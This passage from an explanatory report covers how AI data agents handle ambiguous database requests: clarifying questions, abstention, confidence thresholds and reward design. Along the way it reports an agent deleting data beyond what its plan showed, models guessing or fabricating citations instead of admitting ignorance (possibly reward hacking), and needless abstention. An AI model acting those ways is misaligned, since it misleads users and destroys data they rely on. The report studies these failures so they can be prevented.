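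The later questions were less useful. With a target of ten, the agent asked an average of 4.8 questions that matched a marked ambiguity, 2.9 about non-critical points and 1.8 that the simulated user couldn't answer. The average task has fewer than four marked ambiguities, so some of the matching questions must have asked about the same one. Even so, the target of ten produced the highest accuracy of any method tested on BIRD-Lite. Under the value-of-information rule, that many questions would be excessive for an internal slide but could easily be worthwhile before a deletion.

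Giving the agent more information didn't solve the problem. When it received the full schema, all column descriptions and all available background knowledge at the start, it asked fewer questions, 2.0 on average, and its accuracy fell to 69.6%. Li and colleagues suggest that the extra information made the agent confident too soon.

They next told the agent to explore the data, write a ranked list of questions and ask them before submitting. It planned an average of 4.1 questions but asked only 3.3. After a few replies, it often began writing the query without deciding that the remaining questions no longer mattered. The list was only text in the conversation, and nothing forced the agent to return to it.

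The proposed remedy, PlanPool, stores the questions in a list outside the conversation. The agent can ask the next question, add a new one or drop one that no longer matters, but it can't submit a query until the list is empty.

In the museum task, for example, the agent starts with a list of five questions, including whether to rank the artifacts by a vulnerability score. The user wants the Conservation Priority Index instead, so the agent drops a question about how to calculate part of the vulnerability score. When it learns that `ConservePriorityScore` isn't the index, it adds a question about the index's formula. It asks five questions in all and writes a correct query.

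The table compares PlanPool with the agent left to itself and the agent told to write a plan. BIRD-Full is a similar set of 225 tasks:

| Tasks | Method | Correct | Marked ambiguities asked about | Silent failures | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIRD-Lite | Left to itself | 74.3% | 73.9% | 17.0% | 2.3 |
| BIRD-Lite | Told to plan | 79.5% | 80.8% | 10.5% | 3.3 |
| BIRD-Lite | PlanPool | 81.3% | 87.5% | 8.2% | 4.2 |
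| BIRD-Full | Left to itself | 67.1% | 68.6% | 19.1% | 2.0 |
| BIRD-Full | Told to plan | 69.8% | 78.8% | 11.1% | 2.9 |
| BIRD-Full | PlanPool | 67.1% | 84.6% | 8.4% | 3.6 |

PlanPool made the agent ask about more of the ambiguities on both sets, but it didn't raise accuracy on BIRD-Full. The most accurate method on BIRD-Full, at 70.7%, had the agent review its finished query for unchecked assumptions. With that method, the agent asked about only 71.3% of the ambiguities but solved about eight more tasks than with PlanPool, a difference that could be due to chance.

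On 13.8% of BIRD-Full tasks, the agent without PlanPool asked about every ambiguity and still got the wrong result. With PlanPool, this rose to 24.5%, while silent failures fell by almost exactly the same amount. Asking about an ambiguity only helps if the agent then gets the query right, and here it often didn't, even though it could solve every task when given the right clarifications.

This loss is much larger than the two or three points in ABISS. One likely reason is that the BIRD-Full tasks have an average of 2.77 marked ambiguities, so the agent has to combine several replies, while each ABISS question has one main problem. The agent may also have asked about the right phrase without getting all the detail it needed.

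How an agent records a user's reply can affect the result. Many systems rewrite the user's request to include the chosen reading, but Xu and colleagues found that rewriting sometimes changes a formula or drops a column from the output. Keeping the original request and adding the choice as one extra clause produced the right result 8.5 to 10.5 percentage points more often.

A user's reply may also leave the question unresolved. In Sarwar and colleagues' test of five models, accuracy on the Spider questions was 79% to 82% when the user explained the choice fully, 75% to 79% when the user answered only in part and 63% to 76% when the user gave an unhelpful reply such as "I don't know". In the benchmark's example of an unhelpful reply, the correct response is to explain that the query can't be written, which an agent would miss if it treated any reply as an answer.

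PlanPool has a similar weakness, because asking a question removes it from the list whatever the reply. Li and colleagues tested it with only one model and a simulated user who answered in good faith. For the deletion, the retailer would need a stricter version that keeps the question about C open, and prevents the agent from dropping it, until the owner gives a usable answer. The retailer could enforce this in the database by denying the agent permission to delete from `account` until the owner approves the list of accounts.

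## Abstaining, and answering in part

The owner of the `account` table may never reply. The retailer's agent then still doesn't know what C means, while one manager is waiting for a slide and another for a deletion. It can abstain from each task entirely or in part. Partial abstention matters more in practice, because an agent that is unsure about one code usually knows a lot about the rest of the table.

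### Degrees of abstention

Take the four years of accounts in the earlier tally, and suppose a help page for the retailer's staff confirms that T means "terminated". Only C is then in doubt. The tally has 630 accounts with a T, 450 older accounts with a C (from 2017 and 2018) and 1,660 newer ones (from 2020 and 2021). The agent has five ways to hold something back:

| Degree | Internal slide | Deletion |
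|---|---|---|
| Refuse entirely | Gives no number and explains that C has no reliable definition | Deletes nothing and explains why |
| Prepare without carrying out | Drafts the slide and leaves the number blank | Lists the accounts and writes the `DELETE` statement for the owner to approve |
| Do the settled part | "At least 630 accounts are closed" | Deletes only the 630 T accounts, if the retailer doesn't have to keep them |
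| Show each reading | "1,080 if C changed meaning in 2019, or 2,740 if it has always meant closed" | Lists what each reading would remove, but deletes nothing |
| State the assumption | "1,080, assuming C changed meaning in 2019" | Deletes 1,080 accounts and reports the assumption afterward |

A full refusal helps the manager only if it includes a next step, such as the name of someone who could define C. Without one, the manager may well open the table in a spreadsheet, filter on C and get the wrong number anyway.

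Doing only the settled part has a different weakness, because people can mistake the part for the whole. "At least 630" easily becomes "630" by the time it reaches the slide. Showing the result under each reading avoids this but quickly gets unwieldy, since three independent doubts with two readings each would give the manager eight numbers.

For the deletion, preparing the change for approval is usually best, because the agent does most of the work and nothing is lost if it is wrong. But approval protects the data only if the person approving can see what matters. Grigorev let his agent go ahead with a plan that didn't list what it would delete. A list of 1,080 accounts isn't much better, since few people would read it all. The agent should start the list with the 19 older C accounts that have a recent order, because customers may have reopened them.

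### When a stated assumption is enough

Stating an assumption is the weakest form of abstaining, because the agent withholds only its certainty. How much it helps depends on how often the reader catches a wrong assumption. Suppose the assumption is right with probability p, acting on a wrong one causes a loss L, and the reader catches a wrong one with probability r. Stating the assumption then reduces the expected loss from (1 − p)L to (1 − p)(1 − r)L.

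With the earlier numbers (p = 0.8, a loss of 5 for the slide and 500 for the deletion), a reader who catches half of all wrong assumptions (r = 0.5) cuts the expected loss from 1 to 0.5 on the slide and from 100 to 50 on the deletion. A loss of 50 is still far more than the deletion task is worth. If the agent reports the assumption only after deleting the accounts, r is effectively zero.

The wording affects r too. A note that the count "assumes `status_cd` changed in 2019" is accurate, but a manager who has never heard of `status_cd` can't judge it. "If C has always meant closed, the number would be 2,740" is better, because it shows how much the count depends on the assumption. The manager may not know which number is right, but can see that the question is worth asking someone.

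The note also has to stay with the number. If the manager copies 1,080 onto the slide without the note, the risk is just as large, but it now falls on everyone who sees the slide, and they don't know about it. Labeling the figure "closed accounts (estimate)" would help a little. If another program reads the result, a prose note will probably be lost, so the agent should hold the number back until somebody confirms it.

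Stating an assumption is enough when the people who would be harmed if it is wrong will see it in time and know enough to object. These conditions often hold for an assumption about a date range, but rarely for one about the meaning of an undocumented code.

### Coverage and error

An agent that can abstain needs a way to decide which cases to answer. In selective prediction, a system gives each answer a confidence score and delivers only the answers that score above a threshold. Coverage is the share of cases it answers, and the error rate is the share of delivered answers that are wrong.

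Suppose the retailer has 100 past questions with known answers. The agent would get 76 right if it answered them all. These are the results at four thresholds:

| Answer if confidence is at least | Coverage | Wrong answers | Error rate | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 24 | 24% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 90% | 16 | 18% | 2 |
| 0.7 | 70% | 8 | 11% | 14 |
| 0.9 | 40% | 2 | 5% | 38 |

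Raising the threshold from 0 to 0.5 removes eight wrong answers and loses only two right ones. Raising it from 0.7 to 0.9 removes six more wrong answers but loses 24 right ones. Whether that second increase is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do, as with the abstention threshold described earlier.

Abstaining below a score threshold reduces the error rate only if right answers tend to get higher scores than wrong ones. If the scores were unrelated to correctness, the error rate would stay near 24% at every threshold, and abstaining would only discard answers. An agent that is wrongly sure C means "closed" would still answer at any threshold below its confidence.

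### Stopping at the choice of columns

A system can also abstain before it writes any SQL. *Reliable Text-to-SQL with Adaptive Abstention* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes RTS, which stops when a model seems about to choose the wrong table or column. One BIRD question asks about a type of education, and even with the database's documentation, it is unclear whether the question means the `EdOps` column or the `Rtype` column.

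The obvious approach would be to stop whenever the model gives its next token a low probability. It fails here, because Chen and colleagues had trained their model on examples of the task, and models trained this way tend to be overconfident. Theirs gave its chosen tokens probabilities close to 1 whether they were right or wrong. RTS looks instead at the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that each of its layers produces while it processes a token. Chen and colleagues built the detector in four steps:

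1. They ran the model on questions with known tables and columns, and marked each token where it went wrong. They call this a branching point. After each one, they supplied the correct token and let the model continue. More than 90% of the faulty outputs had only one or two branching points.
2. For each layer, they trained a small classifier to predict from the hidden state whether a token is a branching point.
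3. They used examples held back from training to set a threshold for each classifier.
4. On a new question, RTS combines the five best classifiers and stops if they don't rule out a branching point.

The third step uses conformal prediction, a method that sets a threshold from past errors. Each held-back token gets a score of 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. With the scores sorted from lowest to highest, the threshold ε is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where n is the number of held-back tokens and α is the chosen error level. For a new token, the classifier keeps every label whose probability is at least 1 − ε.

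For example, with 99 tokens and α = 0.1, ε is the 90th-lowest score. If that score is 0.7, the classifier keeps any label with a probability of at least 0.3. If it gives a token a 35% chance of being a branching point, it keeps both labels, "branching point" and "fine", which counts in favor of stopping. At least 90% of the time, the labels it keeps will include the correct one. Combining the classifiers weakens the guarantee to 1 − 2α, or 80%.

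These are the results for choosing columns on BIRD, per 100 questions. In the middle version, a second model checks whether the doubtful column is relevant, and RTS stops only if that model says it isn't:

| | Right, delivered | Wrong, delivered | Needlessly withheld | Rightly withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never abstain | 75.3 | 24.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Stop after a second check | 71.5 | 8.2 | 6.0 | 14.3 |
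| Stop at every warning | 62.8 | 1.7 | 13.5 | 22.0 |

RTS answered 64% of the questions when it stopped at every warning, and it chose exactly the right columns for 97% of those. More than a third of its abstentions were unnecessary.

The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning the new cases and the held-back ones could be shuffled together without changing the statistics. Chen and colleagues describe a variant for data without this property, with a looser guarantee, but they don't study performance under data drift. A company can't assume its questions and tables will stay the same. If the retailer had set its thresholds before the 2019 migration, the guarantee would not have carried over to the new system.

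A less obvious limitation is that the guarantee is an average over all tokens, most of which aren't branching points. If only 5% of tokens were branching points, a detector that never gave a warning would be right 95% of the time, so it would meet a 90% guarantee without catching any of them. In the BIRD tests, RTS did catch at least the promised share of actual branching points, but this doesn't follow from the mathematics.

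RTS also checks only the choice of columns. When it could ask a person at each warning, it found the right columns for 96% of the questions. A separate model then wrote correct queries for 65.2% of them, compared with 58.5% for the best published result with that model. Given perfect columns, the model reached 66.3%, so about a third of its queries were wrong even when the columns were right. These were small models from before 2025, and newer ones write better SQL, but RTS would still not help with `status_cd`, because the agent picks the correct column and there is no branching point to detect.

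People don't need to write SQL to answer the system's questions. In a study with 20 students, those with no SQL experience brought the system to 93.3% accuracy on columns, and those who knew SQL brought it to 95.8%. Dave and colleagues report that users of a follow-up system, RTS+, could get perfect scores on selected sets of queries by answering a few questions, and they call combining measured uncertainty with human help under-explored. But RTS needs access to a model's hidden states, which companies that rent a model over the internet usually don't have.

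### Rosetta's question-answering study

Rosetta, the documentation system described earlier, writes a query and tries to run it before deciding whether to answer. *Metadata Reconstruction from Values Alone* gives the rule for scoring the query. A query gains points if it runs, if the words in the question probably match the right columns, and if Rosetta's confidence in those columns' definitions is high. It loses points if the result has an implausible size or number of rows. Depending on the score, Rosetta answers, asks the user to confirm first, or refuses. It always refuses if the query failed to run. The language model contributes to the score, but ordinary code makes the final choice.

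Helwig tested this on 11 Spider databases at three levels of damage to the schema. A plain language model wrote correct queries for 92% of the questions when the names in the schema were readable and for 42% when they were meaningless. It still answered every question when the names were meaningless, and it gave no warning that an answer might be wrong. Rosetta answered 59% of the questions, and 86% of those answers were correct.

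It is tempting to compare the 86% with the 42%, but the two figures appear to cover different questions. The table below shows all 1,082 of Rosetta's results. The study gives the accuracies and the number of refusals, and the other counts follow from the 59%:

| Rosetta's choice | Questions | Query was correct |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | About 638 | 86% |
| Confirm first | About 285 | 41% |
| Refuse | 159 | 1 of 159 |

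Together these give about 62% correct, which matches the overall rate across every level of damage, including none. That overall rate also includes runs in which Rosetta had the original documentation or definitions that a person had approved. The fair comparison is therefore between 86% and the 62% that Rosetta would have scored if it had answered everything. The improvement is still large, but Rosetta also withheld about 118 correct queries. Nearly all of them were in the "confirm first" group, where a user would have lost only a little time by confirming them.

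The refusals look almost perfect partly because a query that doesn't run can't be correct. A better test is how well the scores rank all the queries. Rosetta's error rate, averaged over every level of coverage, was 0.163. Random scores would have given 0.383 and a perfect ranking 0.085, so Rosetta achieved about 74% of the possible improvement over random scores.

However, the plain language model matched Rosetta on Spider's simple schemas when Helwig let it abstain too. Rosetta's elaborate evidence seems to matter more on harder schemas. On BIRD databases with meaningless names, the plain model's confidence ranked its answers worse than chance, while Rosetta's score still partly separated right answers from wrong ones. For a small database with a few clear tables, a company should probably start with the plain model and the option to abstain.

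Helwig also found that a program trained on general signals, without Rosetta's grading of evidence, ranked the answers better than Rosetta did. But the program had to learn from queries already known to be right or wrong, and a company with undocumented data has few of those. Rosetta's scores shifted in a smaller test with a different language model, so a company that switches models should set its thresholds again.

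### How readily current models guess

Rosetta's code makes the decision because language models differ greatly in how willing they are to admit ignorance. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a set of hard factual questions. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of the questions a model couldn't answer correctly on which it guessed instead of admitting that it didn't know. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives the October results below, and Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives those for November:

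| Model | Month | Guessed when it didn't know |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | November | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | October | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra | October | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | October | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 4% |

The 59% rate covers only the questions GPT-6.2 Astra failed to get right, so it doesn't mean that most of the model's answers were wrong. The model was among the most accurate on the test.

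More cautious models may also give fewer right answers. In September, on an older version of the test, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported that Argon got 50% of the questions right and guessed wrong on 15% of the rest, while GPT-6 Astra got 63% right and guessed wrong on 51% of the rest. Per 100 questions, that is about 8 wrong answers for Argon and 19 for Astra. The firm's net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, was almost the same for both, at 42 and 43. If each wrong answer did twice as much harm as a right one does good, Argon would lead about 35 to 25.

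These rates are weak evidence of how any of these models would treat `status_cd`, because the tests measure factual recall, not work with databases. A data agent can look things up, and a guess that it checks with a harmless `SELECT` query is good practice. Artificial Analysis (2025) similarly distinguishes made-up facts from attempts that might fail but are still useful, as in coding. The rates are also sensitive to the questions, and Argon's fell from 15% to 4% when the firm updated the test.

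They are more relevant when a column holds codes from an outside list, because a model without the list has to rely on memory. In Helwig's test with medical codes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 without Rosetta was given the code for an acid-reflux capsule and named a blood-pressure tablet from the same manufacturer. An agent that guessed like this could fill a patient database with believable errors, whereas leaving the field blank would at least show that something was missing.

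### The cost of abstaining too often

The RTS results show that the right amount of caution depends on the task. Suppose that choosing the right columns gains G, choosing the wrong ones loses L, and abstaining gains and loses nothing. Stopping after a second check is better than never abstaining if L is more than about a quarter of G. Stopping at every warning is the best of the three only if L is more than about 1.3 times G. Stopping after a second check is therefore best for the retailer's slide, where L is half of G under the earlier values, and stopping at every warning is best for the deletion.

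Abstaining usually has drawbacks, though. A manager who needs a number for a meeting may use last year's or get one from a less careful tool. If the agent gives the same vague warning with every answer, people will learn to ignore it, even when it matters. That reduces r, the chance that a reader catches a wrong assumption, for every later answer.

Partial answers avoid much of what is lost by abstaining. If a task only reads data, the agent can nearly always give a range, a minimum, or an answer for each of two interpretations, so it should rarely refuse outright. If a task changes data, the agent can prepare the change and wait for confirmation. Waiting does little harm in the case of the retailer's deletion, but it could do a lot if the task were to block a stolen credit card, because the thief could keep using the card in the meantime.

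Too much abstention can also be hard to notice. In an early run of Rosetta's study, the system never answered a question, which could have been mistaken for extreme caution. The cause was a bug in the test program, which checked every query against the wrong database, so every check failed and all the scores came out too low. The error rate alone couldn't have revealed the bug, because a system that never answers makes no errors. A company should therefore track how often its agent abstains and have someone who knows the data check a sample of the refusals.

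## Training the judgment

A developer can try to train the model itself to judge when to infer, ask or abstain. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a scorer gives each attempt a reward, and training makes the better-rewarded behavior more likely. If a correct result earns 1 and everything else earns 0, even a guess with a 1% chance of being right earns more on average (0.01) than abstaining (0). Execution accuracy follows this scheme, giving 0 to a wrong query, a refusal or a clarifying question.

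### Why ordinary training teaches guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces confident errors to two stages of training. In the first, a model learns to predict text, but some facts follow no pattern it could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong at this stage. The retailer's private meaning of C probably appears nowhere in that text, so the model has little evidence of the meaning except that "closed" begins with a C.

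Later training could teach the model to admit this, but Kalai and colleagues argue that developers optimize for benchmarks that reward guessing. They prove that under right-or-wrong grading, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the model believes about the answer. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined use such grading. The paper's theory of errors excludes ambiguous requests, but the proof about grading covers them because it assumes only that the model doesn't know which answer the grader will accept.

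The paper proposes stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question itself. Its revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), tests this with four models and 4,326 factual questions. As a double check, each model answered twice and abstained if its answers disagreed. This cut errors but also lowered plain accuracy for all four models (from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro), so a developer trying to maximize accuracy would reject it. When the question stated the scoring rule, the double check raised every model's score, including under plain accuracy, where the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining. But stating the penalty wasn't enough by itself. When a wrong answer lost 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the double check, so they would have done better by never answering.

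Later work supports parts of this account. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, found that the share of fabricated citations rose from 4.8% to 56.7% after the training that makes models useful assistants. Naboulsi had predicted that the rise would be greatest where fabrication was most tempting, but it wasn't. The models might instead have been following the instruction to cite sources. The paper's answer to whether rewards are to blame is "possibly, but not proven", because proof would require changing the reward during training.

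Other researchers have changed the reward, although not for citations. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gave a small model, Qwen3-8B, a reward of 1 for a right answer or for admitting uncertainty. On one set of obscure questions, the model then abstained 55.2% of the time and answered 40.2% of the rest correctly, compared with 22.3% before. Per 100 questions, right answers fell from about 22 to 18 and wrong ones from nearly 78 to 27. Since admitting uncertainty got the same reward as a right answer, the safest policy would have been to abstain every time, so something else in the training must have kept the model answering. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for "I don't know" reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models.

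These experiments show that the reward can change how often a model guesses, but not that benchmark scores explain all the guessing in commercial models. Three of the four authors, including Kalai, worked at OpenAI, whose GPT-6.2 Astra still guesses more often than not when it lacks the relevant fact.

### A reward with a price on questions

A penalty for wrong answers discourages guessing, but an agent that can ask for free may ask about everything. A small charge per question prevents that. Suppose a correct result earns 1, a wrong one loses 3, abstaining earns 0 and each question costs c. Suppose also that a question always gets a true and complete answer. For an agent whose best guess has probability p of being right:

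- guessing is worth p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3
- asking is worth 1 − c
- abstaining is worth 0

If c is below 1, the agent should ask when p is below 1 − c/4 and otherwise guess. The table applies this to 100 tasks, of which 40 have p = 0.98, 30 have p = 0.85 and 30 have p = 0.5:

| Reward | Guesses | Asks | Abstains | Expected wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong grading, no credit for asking | 100 | 0 | 0 | 20.3 |
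| Penalty of 3, c = 0.01 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Penalty of 3, c = 0.1 | 40 | 60 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Penalty of 3, c = 0.8 | 70 | 30 | 0 | 5.3 |
| Penalty of 3, c = 1.2 | 70 | 0 | 30 | 5.3 |

If someone always answered the agent's questions correctly during training, the agent would learn to abstain only when the penalty for asking exceeded the value of a correct result. A reasonable penalty would be smaller than that, so some training cases need a data owner who has left, doesn't know the answer or never replies.

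Training with a single penalty would also teach the agent the same caution for every task. On this scale, the earlier values for the retailer are a charge of 0.4, a penalty of 0.5 for the slide and a penalty of 50 for the deletion. The agent should then guess on the slide if its confidence is above 0.733, but on the deletion only if it is above 0.992. To learn both thresholds, it has to train on tasks with different penalties and be able to tell which penalty applies.

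*AskWise* (Liang, Mei and Fan, 2026) shows how the charge affects the choice of policy in a system without such training. In each of 120 sales tasks, the user's intention and three decisions about duplicate records were uncertain, which gave 16 possible combinations. A policy that ran one query and answered was wrong in 580 of 1,920 trials. Asking all four questions every time gave the right answer, but 79% of the questions were irrelevant to the answer.

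AskWise runs candidate queries on possible corrected versions of the data, and asks about a choice only if changing that choice alone changes the answer. It was always right and asked less than one question per task on average. One version asks as soon as it finds a choice that matters. Another runs about 0.62 more queries per task to find the best question, which saves one question in every 40 tasks. The extra queries are worthwhile only if sparing a person one question is worth more than about 25 query runs, which it usually is unless the queries are slow or expensive.

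### Rewarding questions that remove uncertainty

A reward based only on the final result gives an agent little help in working out which of its questions were useful. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, reward each question separately. They trained a small model, called a clarifier, to watch another agent at work and decide when to put a question to the user. The tasks came from τ-bench, a simulation of customer service. The reward is

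R = [log P(G | x, Q, A) − log P(G | x)] / n

where G is the user's true goal written out in n tokens, x is the conversation so far, Q is the question and A is the reply. R is positive if the exchange makes the true goal more probable in the model's estimate, and zero if the clarifier stays silent. A useless question can earn less than zero by adding distracting text. The average reward reached about 0.15 after 200 training steps, which means that a typical exchange made each token of the goal about 16% more probable.

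The clarifier was trained on 500 retail conversations and tested with five agents on 115 new retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. The paper reports that average success rose from 23.6% without a clarifier to 27.3% with it, although its figures for the five agents average 27.0%. The trained clarifier asked 1.2 questions per task. A larger untrained model in the same role asked 2.6, and average success was 23.0%, slightly lower than without a clarifier.

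The gain is modest partly because missing information wasn't the main problem. One of the five agents succeeded on 15.4% of the tasks without a clarifier, 17.8% with one, and only 18.0% when it had the user's full intentions from the start.

This reward measures how much a question reveals, not whether the answer would change what the agent does. A question about C would earn the same reward whether the agent was about to make a slide or delete data. Deng and colleagues also needed the user's true goal to calculate the reward. A company would know that goal only for past cases that somebody has since resolved.

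### Giving the agent the odds and the price

*Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026; not the Ding who led AMBISQL) studies a problem closer to undocumented data. An agent has to answer a question from a data file without knowing which character separates the columns, which one marks quotations or how many lines to skip at the top. The file's name offers a clue. The agent can test each unknown, or write code based on its best guess and see what happens.

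Every test and every run of the code shrinks the reward for a correct answer. If a test multiplies the reward by 0.9 and a run by 0.8, an agent that answers correctly after two tests and one run earns 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 0.65 of the full reward. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 1,400 tasks, each with four different relative penalties for tests and runs. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the model always tested something before running any code, even when a run reduced the reward only slightly.

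The alternative separates estimating the odds from deciding what to do. A small program learns from the training files how likely each format is for a given filename, and the agent sees those probabilities before it acts. Agents trained this way tested more when failed runs carried a larger penalty. Average reward rose only from 0.259 to 0.268, and both agents answered about 99% of the questions correctly.

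In a simpler game, the agent looked for a prize in one of three boxes and could accept a penalty to check a box before choosing. An untrained model followed the best strategy in 23% of games when it wasn't told each box's probability of holding the prize, and in 94% when it was. The comparison is uneven because nobody can play optimally without knowing the odds, but the 94% shows that a small model can weigh the odds against the penalty when it has both. This is a reason for the retailer to give the agent an estimate such as "72% of recent C accounts have ordered this year" rather than rely on training alone to make it cautious about codes.

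A model can also learn to adjust to a stated penalty for each question it asks. In *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025), Berant, Chen and colleagues have one model play the user while another chooses among asking, answering and covering several interpretations. The reward accounts for the number of questions and the length of the final answer. If a question would raise the chance of a correct answer from 0.8 to 1, the assistant should ask when the penalty is 0.1 but not when it is 0.3. A company could then raise the penalty for questions to a busy table owner without retraining the model.

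Several of the same researchers had earlier addressed lucky guesses in *Don't lie to your friends* (Eisenstein, Aghajani and colleagues, 2025). Its method trains a model on its own successful attempts, but only those that used a sequence of actions that succeeds reliably. If "answer at once" works in six attempts out of ten and "search, then answer" works in all ten, the model trains only on attempts that searched. This would help with the retailer's `active_flag`, which gives the right count on the four sample accounts for the wrong reason, but only if the attempts covered enough different data for the guess to fail sometimes.

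### Learning from contrasting replies

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Clarify*, train a model on pairs of replies to the same message, where one asks for clarification and the other answers. (This Chen didn't lead the work on RTS.) Their method, ACT, works as follows:

1. For each message, the dataset supplies the right reply, and another model writes a reply that takes the wrong action.
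2. The model in training writes its own reply. If it takes the wrong action, that reply becomes the bad example.
3. If it takes the right action, a user simulator continues the conversation until the model gives an answer. A correct answer makes the whole exchange the good example, and a wrong one makes it the bad example.
4. Training raises the probability of the good example relative to the bad one.

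One of their three tests, AmbigSQL, consists of Spider questions that a program had altered to make some of them ambiguous. The table compares ACT with ordinary training, in which the model imitates the correct replies. Both started from the same small model:

| Training conversations | Right action, imitation | Right action, ACT | Correct SQL, imitation | Correct SQL, ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
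| 50 | 77.4% | 80.8% | 21.9% | 43.6% |
| 100 | 97.2% | 99.2% | 43.3% | 48.0% |
| 250 | 99.8% | 99.9% | 51.0% | 52.3% |

ACT helps most when there are very few examples. With 250 conversations, training by imitation works nearly as well, and a model trained that way on all 14,000 produced correct SQL 63.1% of the time.

With both methods, the model learned almost perfectly when to ask but still wrote wrong queries nearly half the time. Gemini 1.5 Pro, with ten examples in its prompt and no extra training, chose the right action 79.4% of the time but wrote correct SQL 70.3% of the time. A score of 99.9% for deciding when to ask is suspiciously high, given how often people disagree about which questions are ambiguous. The model may have learned to recognize the program's alterations, which real requests wouldn't contain.

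Shakespeare-SQL, the system in *To RAG or Not to RAG, That Is the Question*, trains a different part of the judgment, which is listing the possible interpretations of a question. It uses reinforcement learning with feedback from another AI model. With 300 training examples, it covered every valid interpretation for 72.6% of AmbiQT's questions, compared with 53.2% for the best earlier system. On an extended version of AMBROSIA, the figures were 73.0% and 30.5%. This training is useful because an agent can't ask about an interpretation it hasn't thought of. But it rewards the model for listing interpretations, not for choosing between asking and acting. It would also help with `status_cd` only if one of the examples taught the model that a code can change meaning.

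### Turning a recorded failure into training cases

A company's own mistakes are a good source of such examples. Suppose the retailer's agent did delete the C accounts. By the time the retailer has repaired the damage, it knows what C means on each account, so it has a correct result to train against.

The case must first restore what the agent could see: the tables as they stood before the deletion, the data dictionary, the loading code, past queries and the agent's permissions. It must leave out anything people learned afterward, including the explanation of the 2019 migration, because that would give the agent the answer. The choice of the right action must also rest on the evidence available at the time, because a reasonable inference can turn out wrong.

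One case with one right action would teach the agent little except to be wary of columns called `status_cd`. The retailer should write matched versions that differ in as few facts as possible, so that each action is right in some of them:

| Right action | Internal slide | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Infer | The loading code shows that C changed meaning in 2019 | An approved, current definition covers every row, and a tested backup exists |
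| Ask | The count will go into ten reports, and the owner replies quickly | The order history suggests that C changed meaning, and the owner is available |
| Abstain | Nobody knows what the old codes meant, so the agent gives only the minimum it can support | The owner has left, and nobody else knows |

Every row includes both tasks because an agent trained only on deletions where it should ask could learn to ask whenever it sees the word "delete". The same approach would work for Grigorev's lost database. The agent should proceed in a version where the state file lists only the duplicates, and stop in a version where it lists the course platform.

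Matched cases may not be enough. Ding and colleagues gave their agent the same file tasks under four different penalties, and it still learned one fixed habit from ordinary reinforcement learning. The cases would probably work better if they also included the probability of each reading, the loss from a mistake and the penalty for asking a question, at least early in training.

Failure records also leave out most of what happened, including misreadings that went unnoticed and guesses that came out right. Including only the failed guesses makes guessing look worse than it is. The retailer should add a sample of ordinary successful runs, after someone has checked how the agent reached its answers.

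### How the training can go wrong

An agent may learn to ask by reflex, especially if training barely penalizes questions and most of the training cases are ambiguous. Deng and colleagues varied the maximum number of questions an agent could ask. Success rose from about 15% to more than 21% at a moderate limit, then leveled off or fell as the limit increased further. Too many replies may have distracted the agent from the task. The obvious protection is including clear requests in the training set and penalizing each needless question.

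An agent can also learn the habits of a user simulator instead of those of people. If a simulator reveals the whole goal in reply to "Can you tell me more?", the agent might learn to ask vague questions. Deng and colleagues used a strict simulator that gave information only when a question was specific and relevant. But a strict simulator might give no credit for a useful open question, such as whether C has ever meant anything else, and the agent could learn to avoid such questions. Training with several simulators, including some that forget things, give wrong answers or don't reply, should make the agent less dependent on any one of them.

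Rewarding a clarifier for how good its questions look is risky too. When Deng and colleagues had a language model grade the questions instead of measuring information gain, the clarifier did equally well on retail tasks, but success on airline tasks fell to 8.0%, compared with 14.3% when no questions were asked.

Wrong reference queries can also, less obviously, train an agent to ask unnecessary questions. Suppose a tenth of the reference queries are wrong, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3, and asking a question subtracts 0.1. An agent that always infers the true meaning averages 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. If the simulator answers questions from the reference query, an agent that always asks will match even the wrong queries and average 0.9. Training would then favor asking about everything, because the simulator's answers reveal the benchmark's mistakes. If the reference query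 for the retailer's task treated every C as "closed", training would reward the agent for deleting current customers.

### Whether the training carries over

There is little evidence on whether the training helps with databases the model hasn't seen. The airline results are the best sign that a habit of asking can carry over to new kinds of tasks, since the clarifier had trained only on retail tasks, and the airline tasks used different tools and rules. Average success on the airline tasks rose from 24.5% to 29.9%. But there were only 50 of these tasks, so the largest gain, 12 points for one of the five agents, amounts to six tasks. The agents also had to find out what customers wanted, not what a column meant.

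In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, the test files were new, but the researchers had generated them the same way as the training files, so the conventions learned by the program that guesses formats from filenames still applied. At another company, the same names could go with different formats, and the program's probabilities would then be wrong. Chen and colleagues say that how well ACT generalizes to larger and more varied tasks needs further study.

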